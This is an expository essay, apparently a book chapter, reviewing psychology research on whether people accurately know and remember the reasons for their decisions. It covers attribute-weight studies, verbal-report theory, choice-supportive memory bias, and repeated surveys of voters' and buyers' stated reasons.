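Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, but the experiments found 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts knew that participants had been asked to attend to how they chose, so ignorance of that instruction can't explain their error.

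They predicted that 36% of people would name the choice method correctly, and 35% and 36% did, so they did not underestimate every kind of self-knowledge. Their low prediction for the weights is roughly what earlier research would have led them to expect.

In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that the weights judges stated differed substantially from the weights fitted to their judgments. People tended to overstate their reliance on minor information and understate their reliance on major information. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study in which 13 professional stockbrokers selected shares using eight indicators. The correlation between their stated and fitted weights was only 0.34, and each indicator was the most important according to at least one broker.

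*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), a study of how parents choose schools, reports that correlations between weights obtained in different ways usually range from 0.40 to 0.70. The result for films falls within that range, and only the results for homes are well above it. Homes may have been easier to report on because so many people used one attribute.

Farber (2026) reports evidence on the other side. He had 471 people make 27 choices between foods described by nine attributes and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% gave top rank to the attributes that their choices implied mattered most, and he concluded that introspective awareness was limited. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to measure one person's weights and method accurately. A mismatch in the food study may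 therefore come from a poor estimate of what influenced the person's choices rather than a poor report.

### Fitting one formula to everybody

Most of the older studies assumed that everyone chooses by a weighted sum. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. A researcher who fits a weighted sum to the other 60% may wrongly conclude that they are mistaken about themselves, because the model doesn't describe how they chose.

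Suppose Ines rejects every flat above £900 a month and takes the nearest of the rest. A weighted sum fitted to her choices would give moderate weights to both rent and distance. If she says, "Once I could afford it, only the walk mattered", she has described her method exactly. But a researcher who compares her statement with the fitted weights will conclude that she underestimates how much she cares about rent.

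In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers use 11 factors to rate the growth potential of shares. Both made substantial use of what he called configural processing, in which the importance of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, strong sales might impress a broker only if the company had little debt. That broker could not give a single accurate weight for sales, because the weight would change with the company's debt.

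Correlated information raises a related problem. Newell and Shanks cite an example from Harries and colleagues in which a doctor judging hypertension treats a patient's body weight and blood pressure as interchangeable, because the two usually go together. To separate their effects, researchers invent patients in whom they don't go together. The doctor may then rely on body weight for one patient and blood pressure for the next, and afterwards call both very important. The regression gives each only a moderate weight, so the doctor seems to have exaggerated. Consistent with this, Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that stated weights matched fitted weights better when they kept the natural correlations between pieces of information.

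*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) shows that the method itself can produce apparent errors. Rakow and his colleagues had a statistical formula that used seven facts about university applicants to predict whether they would be offered a place. They analysed its predictions with the same regression they used on human judges, and the regression identified only five of the seven facts as reliably used. By the usual test, a report that the formula used seven facts would count as an overestimate, even though it was true. Some of the human judges who claimed to use more information than the regression detected may also have been right.

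Rakow also asked mental health practitioners which general description best fitted how they assessed patients. Many chose one in which the information they looked for next depended on what they had already found. Asking people who work this way to give every piece of information a fixed weight forces them to misdescribe how they work.

The wording of the question can also cause problems, because a doctor who rates the "importance" of cholesterol may be reporting how much it matters medically rather than how much it influenced her own decisions. Results were sometimes better when researchers used structured interviews to have people describe their policies. In a study of 19 flight instructors (Ikomi and Guion, 2000, cited by Newell and Shanks), the policies that 12 of them described predicted their judgments more accurately than the fitted weights did.

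It is unclear how much these problems lowered the older correlations, because Morris and colleagues changed more than the model. Their participants made consumer choices with no right answer, whereas the stockbrokers and doctors were trying to predict something and had years of training to remember. The participants were also told to watch how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues argue that any remaining faults in their models add noise and make people look less accurate than they were. That may be true for their task, but it does not make 0.80 a minimum for decisions in general.

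### Recognising one's own policy

People who cannot put their weights into numbers might still recognise them. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed people a set of profiles, each describing how much one person had relied on each piece of information, and asked them to find their own. People did this so well that Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". Yet the correlation between the same people's stated and fitted weights was no higher than usual.

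Some participants may have recognised their answers instead of their policies. A few mentioned remembering exactly how many points they had given an attribute, which could have helped them find the profile built from their own statements. It would have helped less with the profile fitted to their judgments.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), Harries and colleagues reported a harder test. According to Newell and Shanks, British family doctors decided whether to prescribe treatment, such as drugs to lower blood fats, for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 facts, and then rated how important each fact was. Ten months later, 32 of these doctors looked at 12 bar charts of weights fitted to doctors' decisions, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. They did the same with 12 charts of doctors' stated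 weights.

The doctors included the chart of their fitted weights 48% of the time and the chart of their stated weights 50% of the time, compared with 25% expected from choosing at random. So after ten months they had some ability to recognise how they had prescribed, but about half of them did not include the chart of their fitted weights.

The doctors failed to recognize the charts of their own stated weights as often as they missed the charts of their fitted weights. The stated weights were what the doctors had said, so a doctor who missed hers had forgotten her answer, changed her mind or had difficulty reading the charts. Any of these could also have made her miss the chart of her fitted weights, so missing it does not show that she lacked insight when she made the decisions.

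Her success also doesn't show that she remembered her reasons. She had presumably kept treating patients during those ten months, and could have compared the charts with how she prescribes now. Ines would be reasoning the same way if she concluded that she must have decided based on rent because she still decides most things that way. The doctors were also recognising a general policy. A doctor can know that she usually puts cholesterol first without knowing why she prescribed a drug to one particular patient last spring.

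The same limit applies to the experiments with homes and films. The fitted weights summarise a hundred choices, and Ines may have taken one of those flats for its short walk even if rent counted most overall. Morris and colleagues also gave people the list of attributes both when they chose and when they reported, so people did not have to think of possible reasons themselves. The list included nothing like the sunny afternoon. People can be very accurate about the attributes on a list and still miss influences that aren't on it. These results therefore don't contradict the finding that students overlooked the word pairs that made them say "Tide".

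The participants first described in their own words how they had chosen. These descriptions would be the closest equivalent to what Ines tells her colleague, but the researchers did not analyse them in the paper.

### Ericsson and Simon on when to trust a report

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed general conditions for trusting such accounts. They assumed that whatever a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, where she can put it into words. A person who thinks aloud reports these thoughts as they occur, and someone asked immediately after a short task can still recall many of them. Someone asked later has to search long-term memory, and she may miss some of what she thought or confuse it with what she thought on another occasion.

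On this account, people cannot report information they never attended to, so if a researcher asks for it, they have to infer an answer. Asking "Why did you do that?" is therefore risky, because the person may never have thought about what caused the action. Asking "What were you thinking?" is less risky, because the person only has to report what went through her mind. Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson had collected came from asking people for things they had never attended to.

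Suppose Ines had thought aloud at the viewing: "Eighty pounds less than the others. Ten minutes to the office. All right, I'll take it." This would be good evidence that she had considered both the rent and the walk but, like any report made at the moment of choice, it would not show which of them led to her decision.

Morris and colleagues asked people a question that goes beyond what Ericsson and Simon recommended. Nobody thinks "kitchen quality counts for 0.4" while looking at a kitchen, so people had to summarise a hundred choices afterwards. They still did well, and better than observers who had seen the same choices. One possible reason is that a person who has thought "that one's bigger" eighty times remembers having thought it, which an observer can't. People would then still be inferring their weights, but partly from their own past thoughts. Reports are safest under Ericsson and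 Simon's conditions, but people may sometimes be accurate outside them.

The delay between a judgment and the report about it seems to matter in some experiments. Jonathan Evans and colleagues (2003) had people learn to use the results of several tests to predict how suitable fictional candidates were for a job. People received feedback for 80 to 100 predictions, made 40 more without it, and only then rated how relevant each test was. In one experiment, these ratings reliably distinguished relevant from irrelevant tests in just one of three tasks, and the researchers concluded that people had learned largely without awareness.

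Newell and Shanks object that people could easily have forgotten or confused what they knew. Each session contained three tasks, and the tests had the same letters in all three. Someone who had learned that test C mattered for one job might well have confused it with test C for the next. In terms of the five steps, their objection is that Evans and colleagues mistook a failure to keep or retrieve the information for a failure to register it.

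David Lagnado and colleagues (2006) avoided the delay by asking people after every prediction how much they had relied on each piece of information. These ratings closely matched weights fitted to successive stretches of predictions. People distinguished strong from weak predictors fairly early in the task, in both their predictions and their ratings. Maarten Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) changed how useful the information was partway through. People changed what they relied on, and their reports reflected the change.

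Asking someone about her reasons a hundred times could make her choose more deliberately. Lagnado and colleagues checked for this and found that people's predictions were equally accurate with and without the questions. This is reassuring, but the questions could still have changed how people made their predictions without affecting accuracy. Ines might find an equally good flat if a colleague kept asking what she was thinking, but she would probably think about the choice differently.

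### Recording where people look

Fitted weights show which information made a difference to a choice, but not what a person considered and then set aside. Researchers can study that by recording what the person looks at.

In the second study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 family doctors selected while making prescribing judgments. Such a record helps interpret cases where a doctor says blood pressure was important but its fitted weight is close to zero. If she never looked at the blood pressure, she is wrong to say she used it, but if she looked at it for every patient, she may correctly remember considering it and be mistaken only about its effect.

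Zhiwei Guan and colleagues (2006) compared people's accounts of what they had just done with a record of their eye movements. A camera tracked people's gaze while they carried out tasks at a computer, and afterwards they described what they had been doing with the help of a replay. The researchers found that people gave a valid account of what they had attended to, with little sign of invention, and that harder tasks did not make the accounts less valid.

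People gave these accounts of their attention soon afterwards and with a strong reminder, so the conditions were close to those Ericsson and Simon recommended. Ines had no replay when her colleague asked about the flat a year later. Even a perfect record of her gaze would leave her reason uncertain. If she looked at the rent for a long time before signing, the rent may have persuaded her, or she may already have decided on the flat and been checking that she could afford it.

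## Memory experiments on what remains after a decision

Suppose Ines did know, on the day she signed, that she was taking the flat for its low rent. A year later she might remember the act (taking the fourth flat and turning down the other three), the options (such as what each flat cost and how far it was from her office), or the reason (that she chose it for the low rent).

Most memory experiments test whether people remember what they chose or what their options were, because a researcher who sets up a choice knows both. Only a test of memory for the reason directly shows whether people remember why they acted. The other tests still matter because someone who has forgotten her reason has to reconstruct it from what she remembers of the act and the options, and she will get it wrong if those memories are wrong.

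### Keeping the score and losing the facts

Political scientists have suggested that people often forget the facts behind an opinion almost as soon as they form it. Lodge, McGraw and Stroh (1989), in *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*, compare two accounts of how voters judge a candidate. On the memory-based account, a voter who is asked for her opinion recalls what she knows for and against the candidate and weighs it up. On the impression-driven account, she keeps a "running tally", an overall score that she adjusts each time she learns a fact about the candidate, and then forgets the fact.

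Ines could have judged her flat in this way. The points below are invented.

| What Ines notices at the viewing | Points | Tally so far |
|---|---|---|
| Low rent | +3 | 3 |
| Ten-minute walk to the office | +1 | 4 |
| Small kitchen | −1 | 3 |
| Large windows | +1 | 4 |

Her flat scores 4 and the best of the others scores 2, so she signs. Without the low rent, her flat would have scored 1 and she would have taken the other one. She would still have signed without the short walk, because her flat would have scored 3. Her choice therefore depended on the rent and not on the walk, but nobody could tell this from the final score, because many other combinations of points also add up to 4.

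A year later, Ines recalls only the walk and the small kitchen. If she formed her opinion from those two facts, they would cancel out and she would be indifferent to the flat, but if she has kept the tally, she will say she likes it very much. When her colleague asks why she took it, she looks for something that would explain how much she likes it and finds the walk.

The two accounts apply to different situations. People keep a tally when they take in information to form an opinion, as someone looking for a flat does. If they took it in for another purpose and learn only later that they need an opinion, they have to form one from whatever they remember.

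Lodge and colleagues created both situations with 422 adults on Long Island, who read a brochure listing 40 policy positions of a fictitious Republican congressman. Ten of the positions were more typical of Democrats. Most participants rated how much they liked each position and tried to form an impression of the congressman, but 100 rated only how easy each statement was to understand. After a five-minute vocabulary test, everyone gave an opinion of him and then tried to pick out his positions from a list. The opinions of people who had been forming an impression depended on how much they had liked his positions while reading, not on which positions they could remember.

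Forming an impression also affected what people remembered. These readers recognised 69% of the congressman's Republican positions, compared with 55% in the group that judged readability. But they wrongly rejected more of his Democratic positions (26% against 18%) and credited him with slightly more Republican positions that he had never taken (30% against 26%). People who liked him were also more likely to credit him with policies they favoured. If a reader had said she supported him because of his stand on taxes, she might therefore have been citing a position she had wrongly attributed to him. However, the researchers tested only memory of his positions and did not ask readers for their reasons.

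### What voters can name after a month

These readers took the memory test within minutes, but in *The Responsive Voter*, Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995) waited between one and 31 days. They gave 356 adults a page comparing two fictitious candidates for Congress, with seven policy positions and nine personal details for each. Interviewers later reached 211 of them by telephone. Of those reached, 54% could not name a single issue that either candidate had addressed, and most of the forgetting had happened within a week.

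Thinking harder about the candidates made little difference to recall. Half of the participants had answered more than 50 questions straight after reading, including what they liked and disliked about each man. They later recalled an average of 1.06 of the 14 policy positions, compared with 0.74 for the others. Their opinions lasted much better than their memory of the facts, and most still favoured the candidate they had favoured on the first day.

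The contrast between opinions and facts is probably less sharp than it looks. Only the people who answered the extra questions had given an opinion on the first day, so some of them may have remembered their answer. Repeating a rating on a five-point scale is also easier than listing policies over the telephone. The interviewers offered no reminder beyond the candidates' names, so some people who could not name a policy might have recognised it.

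Another study supports the finding that opinions outlast the arguments for them. In 1964 Watts and McGuire gave people a persuasive message, followed them for six weeks, and found that the change in their opinions did not depend on how much of the message they could recall.

In election surveys, what people say they like and dislike about the candidates usually fits how they vote. Lodge and colleagues suggest that this is partly because voters who have forgotten why they prefer a candidate look for considerations that support the preference and give those as their reasons. But the fit between reasons and votes cannot show how often this happens, because voters who correctly remembered their reasons would also give ones that fit their votes.

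The 1995 experiment shows that what people recall can be a poor guide to what they responded to. Each person had rated all of the candidates' positions beforehand, and these ratings correlated at only about 0.27 with their ratings of the few positions they later recalled. Even a voter who remembers some real facts about a candidate may therefore give a misleading picture of why she came to like him. This experiment, too, measured memory of the options and of the opinion itself. The interviewers asked what people remembered about the candidates, not why they preferred one.

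### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

People can also hold on to an opinion when they remember the grounds for it and know that those grounds were worthless. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Regardless of the students' answers, they told some that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly. The researchers then revealed that they had fixed the results in advance. Students who had been told they were doing well still rated their own ability higher than those who had been told the opposite. This effect, called belief perseverance, largely disappeared when the researchers also explained to the students how such beliefs can persist.

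A common explanation is that the students had meanwhile found other support for the belief. A student who thinks she is good at the task may recall that friends often confide in her, and that memory still supports her belief after the false score is discredited. If asked why she thinks she is perceptive, she may cite this memory, which correctly explains why she believes it now but not how she came to believe it. Similarly, Ines may have taken the flat for its rent and be staying for its walk. If she gives the walk as her reason, she may be explaining why she stays rather than why she took the flat.

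The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew on this research in *Change in View* (1986), where he argued that people do not keep track of the justifications for their beliefs. In his example, Karen receives aptitude test results indicating that she is good at science and music but not at history. She concludes that the history course in which she did well must have been easy. Some days later, she hears that the results belonged to someone else. To correct her beliefs, she would have to remember which of them depended on the test, and Harman thinks that people rarely store such information because it would clutter their minds. He concludes that it can be reasonable to keep a belief after losing track of the reasons for it, as long as one does not believe that those reasons were bad.

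The suicide-note experiment only partly supports Harman's claim about memory. The students had heard their false scores minutes earlier and had not forgotten them, but they failed to work out how much of their opinion of themselves depended on those scores. A person could fail in this way while remembering everything, so the experiment measured only the belief that remained, not memory of the act, the options or the reason.

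Harman's point about clutter is also stronger for beliefs than for important decisions. Karen forms beliefs all day and nobody asks her to account for most of them, whereas Ines chooses a flat only every few years and people do ask her why. Remembering the reasons for a dozen large decisions would add little clutter, and each time Ines explains a decision to a friend, she may strengthen her memory of the reason she gives, even if it is the wrong one.

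### Crediting the chosen option with good features

People also distort the memories they keep. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had students choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each with good and bad features. One roommate, for example, was considerate when others were studying but often got drunk enough at parties to pass out. After 5 to 45 minutes of other tasks, the students took a surprise memory test. For each feature on a list, they had to say which option it belonged to or whether it was new.

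To measure bias, the researchers called the two options A and B and worked out how far each student's answers favoured A:

The score adds the share of good features credited to A and the share of bad features credited to B, then subtracts the share of bad features credited to A and the share of good features credited to B.

If a student credits A with 60% of the good features and 40% of the bad ones, and gives the rest to B, the score is (0.6 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The researchers then compared each score with the average for all students, so that a roommate who seemed nicer to everybody would not count as evidence of bias. They reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. If choosing had no effect on memory, the average score would be zero. The actual average favoured the chosen option by 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations in every version of the experiment.

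Students showed the bias mainly by attributing good features to the option they had chosen, and less by attributing bad features to the one they had rejected. In some versions, they also attributed to their chosen option good features that first appeared on the test. They could not have paid attention to those features while choosing, so at least part of the bias must have arisen when they tried to remember.

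This is a modest bias in a fairly good memory. Of the features they recognised, students assigned 74–87% of the good ones and 84–95% of the bad ones to the correct option. The experiment tested memory of the options, but this kind of error can also produce a false reason. If Ines misremembers her flat as having the built-in wardrobe she saw in the second flat, and says she chose her flat for that wardrobe, she must be wrong. If she names a feature her flat does have, we can't tell from the bias whether it influenced her choice.

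### Believing that one chose it

Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested whether the bias follows what people chose or what they believe they chose. In their first experiment, 80 students made five imaginary choices, such as between two cars or two apartments, and returned two days later. In 73 of the 400 cases (18%), they misremembered which option they had chosen, and their memories favoured the one they believed they had chosen. Imaginary choices are easy to forget because they have no consequences, so the 18% is a poor guide to how often people forget real choices, such as which flat they rented.

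The researchers could not tell from this whether students' beliefs about what they had chosen had changed their memories, because a student who happened to remember mostly bad things about one car might have concluded that she had rejected it. In the second experiment, they therefore controlled what students believed. When 61 students returned after a week, each received a sheet that circled one option in each pair as the one he or she had chosen. The sheet circled the wrong option in two of the four pairs that the researchers analysed. The students' memories favoured the circled option just as strongly when the reminder was false (0.50 standard deviations) as when it was true (0.47).

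Participants also reported remembering a feature more vividly when it fitted their supposed choice, even if they had never seen it. Someone who vividly remembers the sunlit kitchen that made her take a flat therefore cannot rely on that vividness to show that the memory is real.

After a week, these students recognised about 80% of the features they had read, but they also claimed to recognise roughly a third of the new ones. This supports the suspicion that some voters who could not name an issue on the telephone only needed a reminder.

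The bias seems to depend on believing that the option one got was the better one. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) summarises two studies that compared chosen options with assigned ones. In 2003, Mather, Shafir and Johnson found the bias among students who had chosen an option but not among those who had been assigned one. In 2006, Benney and Henkel found that it reappeared if people thought someone had assigned the option in their best interest. Without that belief, people's memories slightly favoured the option they had not received.

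One explanation is that people who are unsure which option a feature belonged to infer that they chose the option with more in its favour. This is a reasonable inference, and it helps when they are right about what they chose. In Henkel and Mather's second experiment, students assigned about 60% of the features they recognised to the right option after a true reminder of their choice and about 47% after a false one. Another explanation is that people want to avoid regret. Lind and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet know how much each contributes.

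### One well-supported kind of error

Lind and colleagues sort the ways people might misremember options to suit their choice into four kinds. They base their assessment of the evidence on twelve papers.

| Kind of error | An example with Ines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | She credits her flat with a wardrobe that was in another one | Solid when people assign features from a list |
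| Fact distortion | She remembers the ten-minute walk as five minutes | Found in the few studies that looked for it |
| False memory | She remembers that the letting agent promised new carpets, which nobody had mentioned | Little, and indirect |
| Selective forgetting | She forgets that the kitchen is small | Weak |

The solid evidence comes from tests in which people are given a list of features and assign each one to an option. In ordinary conversation, such as Ines's with her colleague, people have to recall the features themselves. When Depping and Freund asked people to recall features without a list, they found no bias towards the chosen option. The longest delay in any of the reviewed studies was two days. Memories of the options may plausibly become more distorted over a year, but these studies do not show it.

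In one set of experiments, people chose between patients who needed surgery and later tried to recall the figures describing each patient. They distorted the figures that conflicted with their choice more than the figures for the feature they had based it on. If this holds for other decisions, people may remember the facts behind their reasons more accurately than the facts against their choice.

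In other experiments, the distortion began before the choice. People who were already leaning towards one apartment interpreted new information about it as more favourable than it was, and these misperceptions matched their later memory errors. Suppose Ines was already keen on the flat when she looked at the map, and read a fifteen-minute walk as ten. If she took the flat for that reason, and a year later says she took it because it was ten minutes away, she is wrong about the distance but right about her reason.

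### Remembering a kinder act

People sometimes have a motive to misremember what they did. In 2020 Carlson and colleagues reported five experiments with 3,190 people, in which each participant divided money with five anonymous partners in turn. About five minutes later, participants were asked to recall the average share they had given, and they earned a bonus if they were right. In all but the first experiment, they had also said what they considered fair.

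People who had given less than they thought fair tended to recall giving more than they had. This bias did not appear among people who had met their own standard, even if that standard was low and they had given little. Many of those who had given less than they thought fair still remembered accurately. In the third experiment, where even a small error reduced the bonus, 79 of the 143 people in this group remembered their average exactly.

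The researchers considered whether people were filling gaps in memory with what they believed to be fair. If so, people who had given more than they thought fair should have remembered giving less, but on average they did not. The researchers also had a new group repeat the divisions that earlier participants had chosen freely. Those who felt no responsibility for the result showed no bias, even when the amounts were less than they thought fair. Those who felt responsible, even though they had no say, remembered giving more than they had.

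This makes a wish to think well of oneself the most likely explanation, though the last comparison is imperfect. The researchers controlled whether people had a choice but not whether they felt responsible, and people who feel guilty about something they were made to do may differ in other ways. Some participants may also have knowingly misreported what they gave, at a small loss to themselves. The researchers think this is unlikely because the partners were anonymous and the researchers could check every answer.

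These experiments measure memory of the act, and no one was asked to explain how they divided the money. But people who misremember an act may end up explaining something they did not do. Someone who gave 10% because she wanted the money, but remembers giving 30%, may say that she was trying to be fair, which could well explain a gift of 30%.

### Repeating one's own guesses

People can misremember their actions within minutes, even when they have nothing to be ashamed of. In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which they asked a total of 500 people to repeat decisions they had just made. In the first, 300 people tried to uncover all the black squares hidden in a grid and lost a point for each white square they touched. After three more rounds, the researchers showed them where the black squares in the first round had been and asked them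 to repeat their original guesses, including the mistakes. The researchers offered $2 for an exact repetition and $1 for a near one.

People touched an average of 13.8 white squares in the first round, but only 8.6 about two minutes after it ended. Another 49 people, who only had to state the number, said 7.3 on average when the true figure was 12.5, so the drop was not simply due to people hurrying to finish.

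Wrong guesses in this game were also extra actions, so people might have been forgetting actions in general. So in the other two experiments, good and bad players made the same number of choices. On each turn, people picked one of three boxes. One held gems worth points, and the other two held worthless stones. Each box was labelled with a random word and the number of items inside. When the same boxes came up again, people repeated about two-thirds of their choices correctly, twice as many as by guessing. In the second experiment, they remembered 70% of the choices that had won gems and 63% of those that had not. In the third, Sawa and colleagues marked the winning box, expecting the gap to widen if people were knowingly favouring the correct answer. It stayed about the same (69% and 62%).

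The mistakes are more informative than the success rate. One of the three positions never held any gems, and many players learned to avoid it without being able to state the rule. When players forgot that they had picked a winning box and wrongly chose one of the other two, they chose the position that never held gems only about 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Players who misremembered a choice also picked the box with the higher number in about 65% of cases, which would have been the sensible choice originally.

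Sawa and colleagues conclude that people reconstruct their past decisions by combining what they remember deciding, what they believe they would have decided and what they would decide now. Similarly, students in Bem and McConnell's study mistook their new opinion for the one they had held a week earlier.

If Ines reconstructed her reason in the same way, she might draw on a faint memory of a conversation about money, a belief that she is careful with it, and her present fondness for her walk to work. Sawa and colleagues point out that relying on one's present way of deciding works well as long as it hasn't changed. But Ines's rent is no longer low, so if she decided again today, the walk might well matter most to her.

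Some of the wrong answers may be guesses rather than false memories. The players had to pick a box and earned points for picking the right one, so a player who had forgotten did best to pick what she would probably have chosen. The players also had some idea of when they were wrong. In the third experiment, their confidence averaged 61 when they were right and 47 when they were wrong, and 60% of the players in the grid game knew that they had touched fewer white squares the second time.

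The evidence that new knowledge changes memory is weaker than the evidence that people forget their failures. In the grid game, half of the players could learn that the later boards were symmetrical, but they did not remember the first round any differently from the others. In the second experiment, people recalled choosing the position without gems slightly less often than they actually had (24% against 25%), and in the third there was no reliable difference. What players thought they would have done is also hard to separate from what they would do now, since both usually meant choosing the same box.

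All three experiments measure memory of the act. These games would be hard to use for studying reasons, because players had little reason for many of their guesses. For example, a player who opened the box marked "Stairs (4)" might have been able to give only one reason, that four is more than three.

### Asking for reasons a week later

At the end of the second session, Henkel and Mather asked the students to list two reasons for each circled choice, if they could remember any. Of the 61 students, 48 gave reasons for both of the circled choices they had not made and expressed no doubt about having made them. Four said they thought they had picked something else, and nine left at least one of these answers blank. The 48 rated their memories of making the false choices almost as clear as their memories of making the real ones (3.3 and 3.5 out of 5).

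This result extends choice blindness from a few seconds to a week, a delay that makes it less surprising that people accept a false record of what they chose. The students had also just worked through a list of the options' features, so they had plenty of material from which to construct reasons. Seven of the nine who left blanks gave no reasons for any choice, real or false. Henkel and Mather attribute this to forgetting or laziness. If those students had forgotten their reasons, they were aware of it.

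The researchers used the students' reasons only to check that the deception had worked, and did not report them. Even the reasons for the real choices would not have shown how well people remember, because nobody had asked the students for their reasons a week earlier. Surveys that re-interview voters have an earlier answer to compare with the later one.

A better test would combine several of these designs. As Morris and colleagues did, researchers could have people make a hundred choices between flats, then use those choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute. They could ask a random half of the people immediately what had mattered to them, and the other half a month later. If the second half were less accurate, people would have forgotten something they had known. Showing them a few of the original pairs might bring some of it back. For comparison, strangers who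 had seen the same choices could also answer after a month.

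## Field studies that ask people for the same reasons months later

In 2002 the French composer Jacques Loussier sued the rapper Eminem, claiming that the song "Kill You" sampled his work and that its popularity had helped to sell the album *The Marshall Mathers LP*. Eminem's lawyers surveyed people who had bought the album in the previous three years, and only about 1% said they had bought it for "Kill You". This seemed to refute Loussier's claim about sales, provided that people can still say why they bought an album up to three years earlier.

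*How reliable is our memory for our own previous intentions* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study in which Kaasa, Morris and Loftus (2011) asked nearly 600 students why they had bought, downloaded or copied their latest album. Most had acquired it within the previous two weeks. They usually said they liked the artist, the music or a particular song, that someone had recommended the album, or that they needed it for some purpose. When the researchers asked again six months to a year later, 21% gave exactly the same reasons, 30% left some out, and 49% gave at least one new reason.

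Students who had given more reasons at first were more likely to leave some out later, partly because they had more to repeat. A student with a 70% chance of repeating each of three reasons has only a 34% chance of repeating all three. Students who liked their album more also dropped more reasons, perhaps because they had seen less need to think about why they wanted it. If so, some of their first answers may have been guesses.

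The researchers questioned 82 of the students a third time, after another six months to a year. Their reasons changed much less between the second and third interviews than between the first and second. This could easily mislead a court, because a witness who gave the same motive in her last two interviews seems reliable but may have given a different one in the first. The researchers therefore stress the need for a complete record of the first interview.

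The results undermine the lawyers' survey less than they seem to, because the lawyers needed only the share of buyers who bought the album for the song. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 buyers did so. If 50 of them later forget this and 50 others wrongly come to think they did, the survey total will still be 100, even though many of the individual answers will be wrong.

### Four surveys after a referendum

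In May 2018 Ireland voted on whether to repeal a constitutional amendment that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so ruled out almost all abortions. Repeal won with 66% of the vote. In *Misremembering motives*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) asked people for the reasons for their vote about a week later, and again after three, six and twelve months. Each time, people typed their main reasons into one box and any other reasons into a second. The researchers analysed the answers of the 601 people who completed all four surveys, of whom 542 supported repeal and 59 opposed it.

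They sorted the reasons into 30 categories, such as bodily autonomy (a woman's right to choose), protection of the mother's health, and the value of human life. They did not count rewording a reason or moving it from one box to the other as a change.

Fewer than 30% of the follow-up answers contained exactly the same reasons as the person's first answer, and only 11% of people gave exactly the same reasons in all three follow-ups. However, 83% repeated at least one original reason every time, and only 4% never repeated any.

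The 83% figure may overstate how much people remembered, because Yes voters could easily repeat an earlier reason without remembering it. In the first survey, 74% of them mentioned bodily autonomy, and three months later 82% did. If we compare one Yes voter's first answer with a different Yes voter's later answer, both will mention bodily autonomy about 61% of the time (0.74 × 0.82). So a voter who has forgotten her reasons, but knows what people on her side usually say, will often seem to have remembered at least one.

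The group's rankings stayed stable because the same reasons remained popular. Among Yes voters, bodily autonomy came first and the mother's health second in every survey. Compassion for women was third until the final survey, when the argument that Irish women were having abortions anyway overtook it. Among No voters, the value of human life and the legal rights of the unborn remained the top two reasons. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the leading reasons may have kept their places only because they were so far ahead. In an election with many issues of similar importance, the same amount of individual change might alter the rankings.

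A campaigner who asked Irish voters what persuaded them would therefore get much the same ranking of reasons after a year as after a week. But that ranking could still be wrong, for instance if most voters took their reasons from the same posters and would have voted the same way without seeing the posters.

### Are the reasons forgotten or rebuilt?

Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether people forget their reasons the way they forget other things. They compared their results with research on flashbulb memories, which are memories of learning about a dramatic public event. People's accounts of these moments change quickly at first, then more slowly after about a year. If voters store their reasons in the same way and gradually forget them, their answers should also diverge from their first answer quickly, then more slowly.

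According to the reconstruction account, which Sawa and colleagues apply to memory for past decisions, people work out at least part of their answer each time someone asks why they voted as they did. If so, the time since the vote matters less than whether their beliefs have changed. People whose beliefs stay much the same should be about as likely to repeat their first answer after a year as after three months.

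Suppose 100 tenants say soon after moving that they chose their flats because of the rent. The invented figures below show how many might still give that reason later.

| | After three months | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| They forget the reason | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| They rebuild it each time | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the tenants forget the reason, the number who give it again falls mostly early on but keeps falling. If they reconstruct it each time they are asked, the number stays at 60, although they may not be the same 60 tenants.

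The Irish results look more like rebuilding. People were about equally likely to match their first answer after three, six and twelve months. Murphy and colleagues also counted the reasons people dropped or added between one survey and the next. There were 1.64 changes per person between the first two surveys, 1.30 between the second and third, and 1.28 between the last two. The final interval was six months, twice as long as the others, but had no more changes than the one before it.

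The slightly larger change at the start may be partly because people put less effort into the second survey. They wrote an average of 24 words, down from 34 in the first, and shorter answers tend to leave something out. They also gave fewer reasons (the average for Yes voters fell from 1.93 to 1.77).

However, people who remember all of their reasons could also give answers that vary as much after three months as after a year. Ines, for example, might remember three reasons for taking her flat but mention only two whenever someone asks, and not always the same two. Even people who try to recall the same list several times come up with different items on different attempts.

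One Irish voter first explained her vote by saying that her cousin had developed cancer while pregnant, had been unable to travel for an abortion, and had died at 40. In a later survey, she wrote about bodily autonomy, healthcare and separating church and state, and answered "No" when asked for any other reasons. It is hard to believe that she had forgotten her cousin. She could conceivably have forgotten that the death had influenced her vote, but she may equally have been tired of telling the story.

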